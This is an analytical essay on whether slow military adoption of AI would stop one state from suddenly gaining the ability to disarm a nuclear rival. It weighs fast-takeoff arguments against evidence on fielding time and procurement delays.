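# Would slow military adoption of AI prevent a sudden ability to disarm a nuclear rival?

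## The argument and what it has to show

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by making it expect retaliation that would outweigh any gain. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after suffering a nuclear attack. While two rivals both have this ability, neither can gain from starting a nuclear war, but if one lost it, the other could make almost any threat against it.

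Several writers on artificial intelligence think a state could suddenly gain the ability to disarm a nuclear rival, and some think this is likely. They argue that a state whose AI far outstrips human ability would invent the means to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and would have them ready before the rival could react. A common reply is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. A state would need years to turn AI into sensors and weapons, test them, and train people to use them, and a threatened rival could use those years to protect itself. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether the rival can protect itself before the attacker's systems are ready.

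The distinction between a "strike-first" and a "strike-second" capability dates from the 1950s. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND research institute, wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that awareness of the difference had grown only in the previous year or two. A large arsenal that an enemy can destroy on the ground is a poor deterrent, so nuclear states spend heavily to ensure their weapons would survive an attack. The United States spreads its weapons across hardened missile silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire nuclear missiles and survive by moving and hiding.

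### Three ways to defeat a second strike

In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace named three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker can destroy the weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. RAND's 1959 memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* gives much the same list from the defender's side: delivery vehicles that survive and can penetrate enemy defences, surviving centres of decision, and a protected flow of information to and from those centres.

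A disarming strike is an attack meant to leave a rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Strategists call the destruction of the entire arsenal a "splendid first strike". Silos are easy to find, but a warhead has to land almost on top of one to destroy it, and silo missiles can launch faster than any others. Submarines are vulnerable once found, but they patrol tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks radar. Each may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could make the strike fail. Mobile launchers hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, stresses that an attacker must deal with all of these at once. It must also stop the rival from launching on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles.

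The networks that carry warnings and launch orders are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American version, including infrared satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Even a successful attack on NC3 might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain no longer exists. But disrupting NC3 could still give the attacker time to hunt for launchers and submarines.

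Missile defence has to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit them, all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy mentions US talk of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but certainly not Russia's.

An attacker can combine these methods, and good interceptors would allow a less thorough strike. Strategists have long disagreed about how thorough it must be. Theorists of mutual assured destruction hold that destroying 90 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. Advocates of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. An attacker willing to accept some retaliation could also be ready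 to strike sooner than one that insists on none.

### The claim that AI could do it quickly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors and analysis could then locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage the nuclear forces there, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

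Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years to bring "complete dominance". If AI improves explosively, he thinks a few months might be enough, perhaps through hacking and smaller drone swarms before any broad deployment. He acknowledges "the many frictions that could slow things down" but doesn't estimate them. His main historical illustration is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. But the coalition's lead consisted of guided munitions, stealth aircraft and tank sights that its forces already possessed and had trained with, so the war is good evidence for what a fielded advantage can do but little evidence of how soon a scientific lead becomes one.

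Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider Aschenbrenner's scenario of sensors and drones and are unsure about it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They agree that the consequences would be dire, since the leading state could soon be the only one with nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons are old and simple technology, they aren't connected to any network that an attacker could hack, and physics limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries through churning seawater. The systems that carry launch orders may be more exposed. Goldstein and Salib mainly doubt whether AI could disarm a rival at all. The adoption argument is about when AI could do so, and it can be made even if one accepts that AI could.

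Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present a second influential version in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state overpowers its adversaries but leaves their nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it upends the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy. They suggest that a monopoly could come from advances such as a "transparent ocean" that reveals submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile launchers, or a missile shield. They also treat superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They calculate that if AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Building satellites and underwater sensors would not automatically speed up by the same factor.

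More recent statements are less sweeping. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is not certain that nuclear deterrence would fail, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he says powerful AI might find ways to detect submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear systems or attack the satellites that spot launches. He considers the stakes too high to assume that it couldn't. Pimpale expects a gradual change. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, so that the leading state could afford radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors on a scale it couldn't before. In his scenario, the attacker builds openly for years and still wins, because the defender pays far more for each countermeasure.

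### The reply from slow adoption

Winter-Levy argues that military adoption would generally still lag even in a fast takeoff, a rise of AI from about human level to far above it within weeks or months, that removed most of the technical obstacles to a disarming strike. States, he says, "don't generally integrate advanced technology at the same speed" as the technology changes. They have to test it, rewrite doctrine (the agreed methods by which armed forces plan and fight) and adjust their bureaucracies. This is harder than usual for a disarming strike, because the attacker must coordinate thousands of steps with no room for error, must avoid alarming the rival into striking first, and cannot try the plan out on the real targets. Ordinary military adoption tolerates a system that fails one time in twenty and improves with use, but a single failure in a disarming strike could lead to the destruction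 of the attacker's cities.

Others with experience of armed forces also see adoption as the bottleneck. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for their 2026 OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and much less on the technology. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to argue that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades after their invention to spread into regular use. The thesis that AI is a "normal technology" extends the point to the whole economy.

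Winter-Levy says the length of the delay in this case is unknowable and expects it to vary greatly between states and leaders. He and Lalwani add that leaders may refuse to use the ability to disarm a rival even if they have it. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. Such restraint may well be real, but it is separate from slow adoption, and the claim about slow adoption has to hold without it. A president's reluctance could last for decades or disappear in a crisis, so the rival could not know how long it had to prepare.

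### When a window opens

Whether a build-up is sudden depends on how long the rival needs to respond. Even a ten-year build-up is sudden for a rival that needs fifteen years. Winter-Levy compares the speed at which AI progress turns into military advantage with the speed at which threatened states adapt. It helps to separate adaptation into noticing a danger and acting on it, because a state can be slow at either.

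Start the clock at the technical breakthrough. Fielding time is how long the would-be attacker takes to get from there to a force that can use it. Warning lag is how long the rival takes to notice the breakthrough or the build-up. Response time is how long the rival then needs to protect its nuclear forces. The attacker is ready when the fielding time has run out, and the rival is safe when the warning lag and the response time have both run out, one after the other. A window of vulnerability, a period in which one side can disarm the other because protection has not caught up, therefore opens only if

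fielding time < warning lag + response time

and it lasts for the difference between the two sides.

Suppose the attacker needs six years to field its force, which is slow to anyone who expects a fast takeoff. The rival notices after two years and needs seven more to build quieter submarines and disperse its launchers. It is therefore open to a disarming strike from year six to year nine, even though the attacker adopted AI slowly. If the rival had needed only three years to respond, it would have been safe in year five, a year before the attacker was ready.

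If AI sped up everything in this example tenfold for both sides, the window would shrink from three years to under four months. That is still ample time for an attack with missiles that fly for half an hour, provided the attacker knows the window is open. Rehman doubts the attacker would know, and expects decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding to be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time.

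Learning of a new capability a year earlier helps the rival as much as the attacker taking a year longer to field it. If the warning lag is longer than the fielding time, the rival starts to act only after the attacker is ready, so a window opens however fast the rival can respond. Winter-Levy sees this danger in AI that processes intelligence a state already collects, since outsiders may see no change. By contrast, they would easily notice a state filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield. Pruet and colleagues raise a related uncertainty about whether AI will make major scientific discoveries inside a datacentre, with little for outsiders to observe.

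Evidence also does not always convince people at once. American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters in the days and weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, but Rehman recounts that some senior officials in Washington were not convinced until they saw further intelligence. He expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence.

The attacker's fielding time ends only when every indispensable system works, including those that track submarines and find trucks, whereas the rival is safe once any one sufficient part of its arsenal is secure and can receive orders. This favours the defender, unless its only adequate measures are slow. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up undersea sensing research tenfold from 2030, so that the field makes a century's progress by 2040. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed,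 detection science would be fifty years past the level once expected for the end of that boat's service life. But the scenario compares the pace of science with the pace of shipbuilding, and a network of working sensors would also take time to build.

Some who expect deterrence to fail emphasize how slowly the defender would adapt. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that nuclear arsenals give a state time, but argues that a state without comparable AI could not harden its forces fast enough to benefit. A reply to this argument has to show both that the attacker would take years and that the defender could harden its forces in that time.

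### What fielding time consists of

Fielding a system means giving it to trained units that can use it in operations. To field a fleet of underwater drones that trail a rival's submarines, engineers must first design a vehicle around a method of detecting submarines, with enough battery life and a way to report back. To buy the drones, a government must agree on what it wants, find the money and sign contracts. Manufacturers need factories and parts suppliers. Testers must establish whether the drones can find submarines in rough seas while the submarines' crews try to escape. Integration connects the drones to satellites, command posts and weapons, so that a detection can lead to an attack within minutes. Operators and analysts need training, and commanders need doctrine that sets how certain a detection must be before anyone acts on it, and in what order to strike.

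These steps partly overlap, so fielding usually takes less time than doing them one after another. Crews can practise on simulators while the factory is still being fitted out, and staff officers can draft doctrine from early trials. Governments in a hurry also start production before design and testing are finished, a practice called concurrency. But fielding still takes at least as long as its longest step, and a failed test can force engineers to redesign the system after the factory has begun work. Some methods also need less of certain steps. An AI model that searches images from satellites already in orbit skips most of production, but someone still has to test it, connect it to the forces that would strike, and decide how far to trust it.

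## The "AI as normal technology" view and whether it covers armed forces

The argument that armed forces will adopt AI slowly has a civilian counterpart about the whole economy. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, perhaps quickly, and its effects to lag well behind. This reasoning appeals to anyone who doubts that a state could suddenly disarm a nuclear rival. But Narayanan and Kapoor did not write it about armed forces, and parts of it depend on courts, regulators and customers that armed forces can often ignore.

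### From a method to a changed organisation

Narayanan and Kapoor split AI's path from the laboratory to society into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Second, companies build products on it. Third, people start using the products and learn what they are good for. Fourth, organisations, rules and working habits change to fit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming: a language model, a code editor built on it, individuals who make simple apps with the editor, and eventually "extreme personalization".

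Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Research can slow because researchers crowd around fashionable ideas (they neglected neural networks for decades) or have to wait for better chips. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on these limits because they think AI does most of its good or harm when people use it, whatever the pace of research.

Turning a method into a product takes longer where mistakes cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours because losing games did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and the data from those drives improved the software further. That loop took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars crash freely and had to widen the range of conditions a little at a time.

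Once a product exists, people still have to find uses for it. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Reorganising work around a new technology can take even longer. Electric power hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but a lot from laying out whole factories around the production line, which also required them to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

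Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be especially slow where errors can ruin lives. In earlier work, they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime or which child is at risk of abuse. Most of these tools still use decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables. They think the main reason is safety, since a more complex model is harder to test for every situation that might arise.

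The main example of a failure in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model could partly copy the doctor's diagnosis. A submarine detector could fail in much the same way. Any recording labelled as a rival's submarine comes from a boat that somebody had already found, so a detector that does well on such recordings may only recognise boats that are noisier or less carefully operated.

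These cases come from hospitals, courts and public roads, where a regulator can forbid a product and an injured person can sue. They show how slowly institutions adopt AI under those pressures, but they are weaker evidence about armed forces, which write many of their own safety rules and can suspend them.

### Limits that better AI would not remove

Many forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each model designs a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would mainly speed up the invention of methods. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A model that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait a year to learn how a drug affects patients over a year. The redesign also would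 not replace the mid-twentieth-century technology that air traffic controllers still use, despite the enormous cost of keeping it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, though they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the limits themselves. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group argues that self-driving cars probably took two decades because AI learns less from each example than people do, and that AI could improve at this as it improves at other things. This is a good reason to expect shorter development loops, but even a quick learner needs some time on the road, and an AI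 that hunts submarines would likewise need some time at sea.

Some external limits are also much easier to lift than others. A government can waive its own testing rules, for example, but it can't change how far sound carries in seawater. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give this difference more attention than Narayanan and Kapoor did in earlier writing. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace more than AI's abilities will. But they also call for "serious reforms" to institutions, and they criticise people who treat a bottleneck as the end of the discussion. They give the example of medicine, where sceptics correctly answer predictions of rapid cures by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors want to ask next whether simulation or different regulation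 could speed up the trials.

They also say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. Planning a disarming strike involves both kinds of task. Software can check whether a missile's trajectory reaches a given silo, but nobody can check in advance whether a surprised and frightened rival will behave as the plan assumes.

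The military version of the question about clinical trials is which parts of a long fielding time a determined government could cut. The answer does not follow from the general thesis, because it depends on the weapons involved and on which rules the government is willing to drop.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about military AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor twice exclude military AI from their analysis. In a passage on arms races, they explain that it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". They later argue that nuclear power is a better comparison for civilian AI than nuclear weapons are. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, because a country with unsafe reactors mainly endangers itself. They exempt military AI from this argument, calling it an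 area of concern but not considering it further.

Their later statements of the thesis do not fill this gap. The September 2025 guide does not discuss how armed forces adopt AI, and none of the four theses that sum up their position in November 2026 is about armed forces. Kapoor and Narayanan did make a relevant remark in May 2026. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues the essay, that someone who wants to misuse AI "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were explaining why their argument about jobs, which depends on slow diffusion, differs from their argument about misuse, which depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

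Narayanan and Kapoor had criminals and other malicious users in mind, but the remark also applies to some of what a state might do. A small team could break into a rival's command networks without an entire navy having to change how it operates. Destroying the rival's submarines and missile trucks would take large organisations working together. So even on their own reasoning, slow adoption protects better against a strike on the weapons than against an attack on NC3.

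"AI as Normal Technology" does not apply its thesis to a sudden disarming strike, so anyone who cites it against that possibility is making their own inference. The inference is reasonable where the delay comes from physical trials or from reorganising a large institution, but much weaker where it comes from liability, regulation or the fear of losing customers.

### Whether armed forces have weaker brakes

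Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, bases his criticism on this exclusion. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), he accepts that AI may spread gradually through civilian life but thinks armed forces are already in "a full sprint". He gives three reasons why the things that usually slow adoption work badly in armed forces.

Rivalry is one difference between armed forces and civilian organisations. A hospital loses little by waiting for a better product, but a commander who waits may face an enemy who has already adopted the technology. Armed forces therefore prepare for the worst case and adopt under uncertainty. In its AI Acceleration Strategy, the Pentagon describes adoption as a race in which "speed wins". It also tells officials to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Civilian firms mostly decide for themselves when to adopt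 a technology, and Sullivan sees no private-sector equivalent of such an order.

Sullivan also argues that armed forces can shift the consequences of failure onto others. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It could back four competing suppliers at once because taxpayers would bear the loss if some of them performed poorly. Sullivan uses Gaza and Ukraine to argue that soldiers and civilians suffer the harm from unreliable systems in war.

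His remaining reason is secrecy. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but evidence that a targeting system picked the wrong building may be classified or hidden, and officers have reasons to report success. Sullivan cites military research that found about half of incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 came from misidentification. Parts of the Acceleration Strategy are also classified.

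Sullivan makes a strong case that armed forces can adopt AI software quickly. His evidence is mostly chatbots and systems that recommend targets, which run on computers and feed into existing weapons. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a similar case in which US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in its Iran operation through an existing platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System. There is also some doubt about how strongly rivalry is driving adoption. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He thinks the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", which the side with the more adaptable organisations will win, and he rejects the phrase "arms race".

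Sullivan's three reasons also apply unequally to a disarming strike. Rivalry applies in full, but the attacker would itself suffer from failure, because a failed strike exposes its own cities to retaliation. Even a leader willing to waste $200 million on a bad chatbot has every reason to demand much better evidence before risking the country on a submarine detector.

Secrecy makes that evidence harder to get. A state that hides its failures from outsiders often hides them from its own leaders too, and it loses the outside criticism that makes civilian products more reliable. Fielding could then take longer, since engineers cannot correct faults that nobody reports, while leaders could come to believe sooner that the force is ready. A strike launched on that mistaken belief would probably fail to disarm the rival, but the rival would still suffer the attack, and others would suffer the retaliation.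 The slow-adoption argument concerns the actual ability to disarm a rival, and slow adoption offers little protection against a leader who wrongly thinks that ability exists.

### Whether the fastest adopter sets the pace

The AI Futures Project objects instead that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Hospitals choosing a sepsis tool are among the most cautious adopters, and the group argues that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors started using chatbots while hospital committees were still deliberating over official tools. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. A general-purpose model needs little installation, and people can consult it much as they would a junior colleague.

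In the group's scenario, the only adopters that matter much are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI, so they can use each model to help build the next. Politicians and their staff can use AI to change policy. For the military, the group cites the four Pentagon contracts of mid-2025, together worth up to $800 million. *AI 2027* had forecast contracts like these for late 2026.

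Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, how much, or for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. That is far below the 76 per cent, which shows how much the result depends on what a survey counts as use. All these figures predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how much doctors use AI now.

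For a disarming strike, the AI Futures Project is right that average adoption hardly matters. If one state acquires the ability, its rival is in danger however slowly other states adopt AI. The attacker would also tend to be an eager adopter, since a cautious state would be less likely to attempt such a strike.

But an eager state still needs every indispensable organisation to do its part. A president's staff might use a new model on the day of its release, and a laboratory might use it within the hour, while the shipyard that has to build the vessels for laying underwater sensors takes years. The most aggressive adopter can set the pace of competition between states, but the attacking state can move only as fast as its slowest necessary participant. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this, acknowledging that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where people must build robots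 and refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them, partly by dealing with bureaucracy. The prospects for a disarming strike depend far more on whether those barriers would last for months or years than on how many officials use chatbots.

### Cost and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. This helps explain why armed forces adopt some innovations within months and others over decades. Cost includes the price of each unit and depends on whether a civilian market has already paid for the underlying technology. Organisational change is greatest when a force must rethink its main task, which is hardest for old institutions that spend little on experiments. Horowitz calls a state's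 ability to meet both demands its adoption capacity.

Cheap innovations that fit existing routines spread fast and widely. If an innovation fits existing routines but is expensive, the richest states acquire it first and stay ahead. If it is cheap but disruptive, newcomers may do better than established powers because they have fewer routines to dismantle. Innovations that are both expensive and disruptive spread slowly and to few states, which can give the first successful adopter a long lead.

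Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recounts that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Britain had the world's best battleship fleet, so its admirals first saw the carrier as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz warns that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI, because officers find it hard to argue for disruptive change in a force that already sees itself as the best. The state with the most advanced AI may well be a leading military power too, so the same resistance could slow its adoption of AI for a disarming strike.

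Horowitz's theory mainly explains how innovations spread from one state to another. A would-be attacker may be the first to use the technology, in which case it also has to discover how to use it, as the Japanese and American navies did. So Horowitz's two variables should, if anything, understate the first user's difficulties.

Horowitz regards AI as an "enabler" with many uses, like electricity, so his variables give no single answer for AI as a whole. A chatbot for staff work, such as drafting reports or summarising regulations, requires little money or organisational change. Technology companies have already paid to develop it for civilian customers, and the staff already have computers. Even states that cannot afford to train such a model can license one, as the Belfer Center notes. An officer who drafts a supply plan with a chatbot keeps the same job and the same superior, and can read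 the draft and correct it. The Pentagon signed its contracts in mid-2025, and by March 2026, Sullivan reports, it had deployed advanced AI tools to millions of personnel. Access spread within months, though many of those people may rarely use the tools, as with civilian chatbots.

Searching the whole ocean for submarines, by contrast, would require a large number of specialized sensors. If missile submarines patrol 30 million square miles and each sensor can detect one within 10 miles, a sensor covers about 314 square miles and the attacker needs more than 95,000 of them, before allowing for overlap or breakdowns. No civilian market has paid to develop these sensors, and crews must place and maintain them and replace any that the rival removes.

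AI could greatly reduce this cost. If better analysis of faint signals extended the range to 100 miles, each sensor would cover a hundred times the area and fewer than a thousand would be enough. The physics of seawater may not allow such a range, but even if it does, the organisational problem remains. The navy would have to follow every missile submarine at once for months. Sonar operators, satellite analysts and nuclear planners, who normally work in separate organisations and guard their own secrets, would have to share information within minutes. Admirals might have to give up ships and aircraft to pay for a network that no one had used in war.

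The navy would also need to know that the search worked all year round. Sound travels differently through warm and cold water, so a system that performs well in August may lose its targets in February. Testing it in every season would take a year, however quickly AI designed the system. The trial could begin only after the navy had put enough sensors in the water, and any serious fault it exposed would mean changing the system and testing again. The search could not be adopted as quickly as a chatbot, which can spread in months because users can judge each answer as it comes and a bad one does little harm. The search would be useful for a disarming strike only once the whole network worked and its commanders had good reason to trust it.

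Horowitz adds that states find it harder to copy technology from purely military research than technology with a large civilian market. A rival could probably license or build a comparable chatbot soon after the attacker did, but might take many years to match an ocean-wide search for submarines. To preserve its deterrent, though, the rival only needs to keep enough of its own submarines hidden, which may require different and perhaps cheaper measures.

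Many military uses of AI fall between these two cases. Software that searches existing satellite pictures for missile trucks is cheap to distribute, and it changes analysts' work only slightly if they use it to prepare a weekly report. Using it to strike trucks before they drive away is far more disruptive, because analysts and missile crews who have never worked together would have to act as one team.

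## Designing, buying and building the sensors and weapons

An attacker would need more than an ocean-wide search for submarines. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* details the rest of the equipment. Engineers already understand most of the technology, but no state has built it in the necessary quantities, so buying and manufacturing would take up much of the time an attacker needs to field it.

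### What an attacker would have to build

To follow mobile launchers, the attacker would need a constellation of radar satellites. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path into a detailed picture, and it works at night and through cloud. Pimpale thinks that even without help from AI, a state could build a constellation today that tracked trucks continuously across an entire country. The United States is developing such satellites and plans to launch the first in 2028.

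Submarines are harder to follow, because every sensor that might find one has a serious limitation. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a submarine moving fast or close to the surface. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, reaches about 200 metres down but does not work through cloud or sea ice. A magnetic detector that China developed in 2017 could work from 6 kilometres away. Ships can tow sonar that emits sound and picks up the echo from perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres away, but the sound also reveals the ship. Pimpale therefore expects an attacker to need several of these methods at once, plus a large fleet of underwater drones to follow each submarine after a satellite has found it. A compact detector for the neutrinos from a submarine's reactor could replace much of this equipment, but nobody knows whether one is physically possible.

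The attacker would also have to strike quickly. A missile fired from a submarine near the rival's coast, on a flatter path than usual, could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation. A one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine within about 2.25 miles. But a submarine moving at only five knots travels that far in less than half an hour, so a satellite sighting from an hour earlier would be too old to target it.

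Finally, the attacker would need interceptors for any missiles that survived. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired them all at separate warheads, it could expect to stop about 24. The attacker Pimpale describes has thousands of cheaper ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit. He considers missile defence what makes the plan workable.

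An attacker would need fewer new sensors and weapons for a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, so the attacker would mainly have to find the few submarines on patrol. It would still want interceptors. If the rival became suspicious, it could also disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea.

Pimpale expects that, even with advanced AI, new satellites would take at least a year or two and a network for tracking submarines would take two to four years. He estimates that the whole build-up would take two to five years. He is especially unsure how much AI could speed up manufacturing, because factory workers rely on know-how that nobody has written down, which makes it hard for AI to learn.

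### From a requirement to the first units

A major American weapon begins with a requirement, a statement of what the weapon must do. The military service then puts the project into its budget request, which it starts preparing well over a year before the money becomes available. If Congress doesn't pass the budget on time, a temporary measure called a continuing resolution usually holds spending near the previous year's level and forbids new projects.

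Once the money arrives, the government invites bids and signs a contract. During development, the contractor designs the system, builds prototypes and tests them. Officials review the results and approve production, at first in small numbers. The programme reaches "initial operational capability" when some units have received the system and can operate and maintain it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, measures how long major weapons programmes take. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 programmes that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from their formal start. Another 17 that had not reached it expected to take 149 months on average. The remaining 15 either had a classified date or had not reported one. Some of these were so late that their managers were still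 working out a new schedule, and including them would probably raise the average for unfinished programmes. GAO also found eight programmes that had postponed tests or production decisions without changing the date they expected to reach initial capability, and it expects more of those dates to slip.

These averages understate fielding time because they begin with a formal programme, often years after the scientific breakthrough, and end when the first units are ready, usually well before the whole force is. But GAO studies the most expensive weapons that the United States buys in peacetime, such as aircraft carriers, and some of what an attacker needs is simpler and might take less time.

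### The faster pathway

The Pentagon has a quicker route, the middle tier of acquisition, which gives a programme five years to produce a working prototype or start fielding a system. It can work well when the technology is ready. The F-15EX, an updated version of a fighter in service since the 1970s, reached full production within five years.

But 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined from 2018 to 2025 entered this route with immature technologies. GAO sees growing evidence that the route does not deliver usable equipment faster. The programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber began on this route, and the Air Force now expects the first capability 14 years after the programme began.

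Some of the delayed programmes resemble parts of a disarming force. The US Navy began developing Orca, an underwater drone about the size of a railway carriage, in 2017. The first prototype arrived in September 2025. It was about five years late because the makers had trouble finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth. A drone that had to follow a submarine quietly for weeks would probably be harder to build than Orca, which is designed to lay mines.

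The Navy is also buying new ships that tow listening equipment through the ocean. It expects the first in July 2031, four years later than it had planned a year before. In January 2026 the main design work was about 20 per cent complete.

Satellites have had shorter delays. The Space Force planned to launch the first batch of a new group of missile-tracking satellites no earlier than May 2026, 13 months late, after problems getting sensors and laser communication terminals. So it seems reasonable for Pimpale to expect satellites to be among the quicker parts of the build-up.

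Software can also be slow to develop. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground system for controlling GPS satellites. It accepted the system from the contractor in July 2025, found extensive problems when it tested it with the rest of GPS, and cancelled it in April 2026.

### Columbia, Sentinel and Golden Dome

The Columbia-class submarine will carry American nuclear missiles into the 2080s. The Navy started the programme in 2011 and expects the first boat to be operational in October 2030, almost 20 years later. By July 2025 that boat was at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, and the Navy now expects delivery in March 2029.

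The shipbuilders have moved the submarine's main sections to a yard in Groton, Connecticut, which has spare workers, and hope to save more than a year. GAO warns that they would have to work much faster than they have so far. They may also have to do jobs out of order, which is slow because people have little room to move once equipment fills the hull.

An attacker might want more attack submarines to hunt a rival's boats, though it wouldn't need Columbias to disarm the rival. The American companies that build Columbias also build attack submarines, at about one a year, half the rate the Navy wants. Both attack submarines they delivered in 2025 were more than three years late. GAO blames late parts and a shortage of experienced workers.

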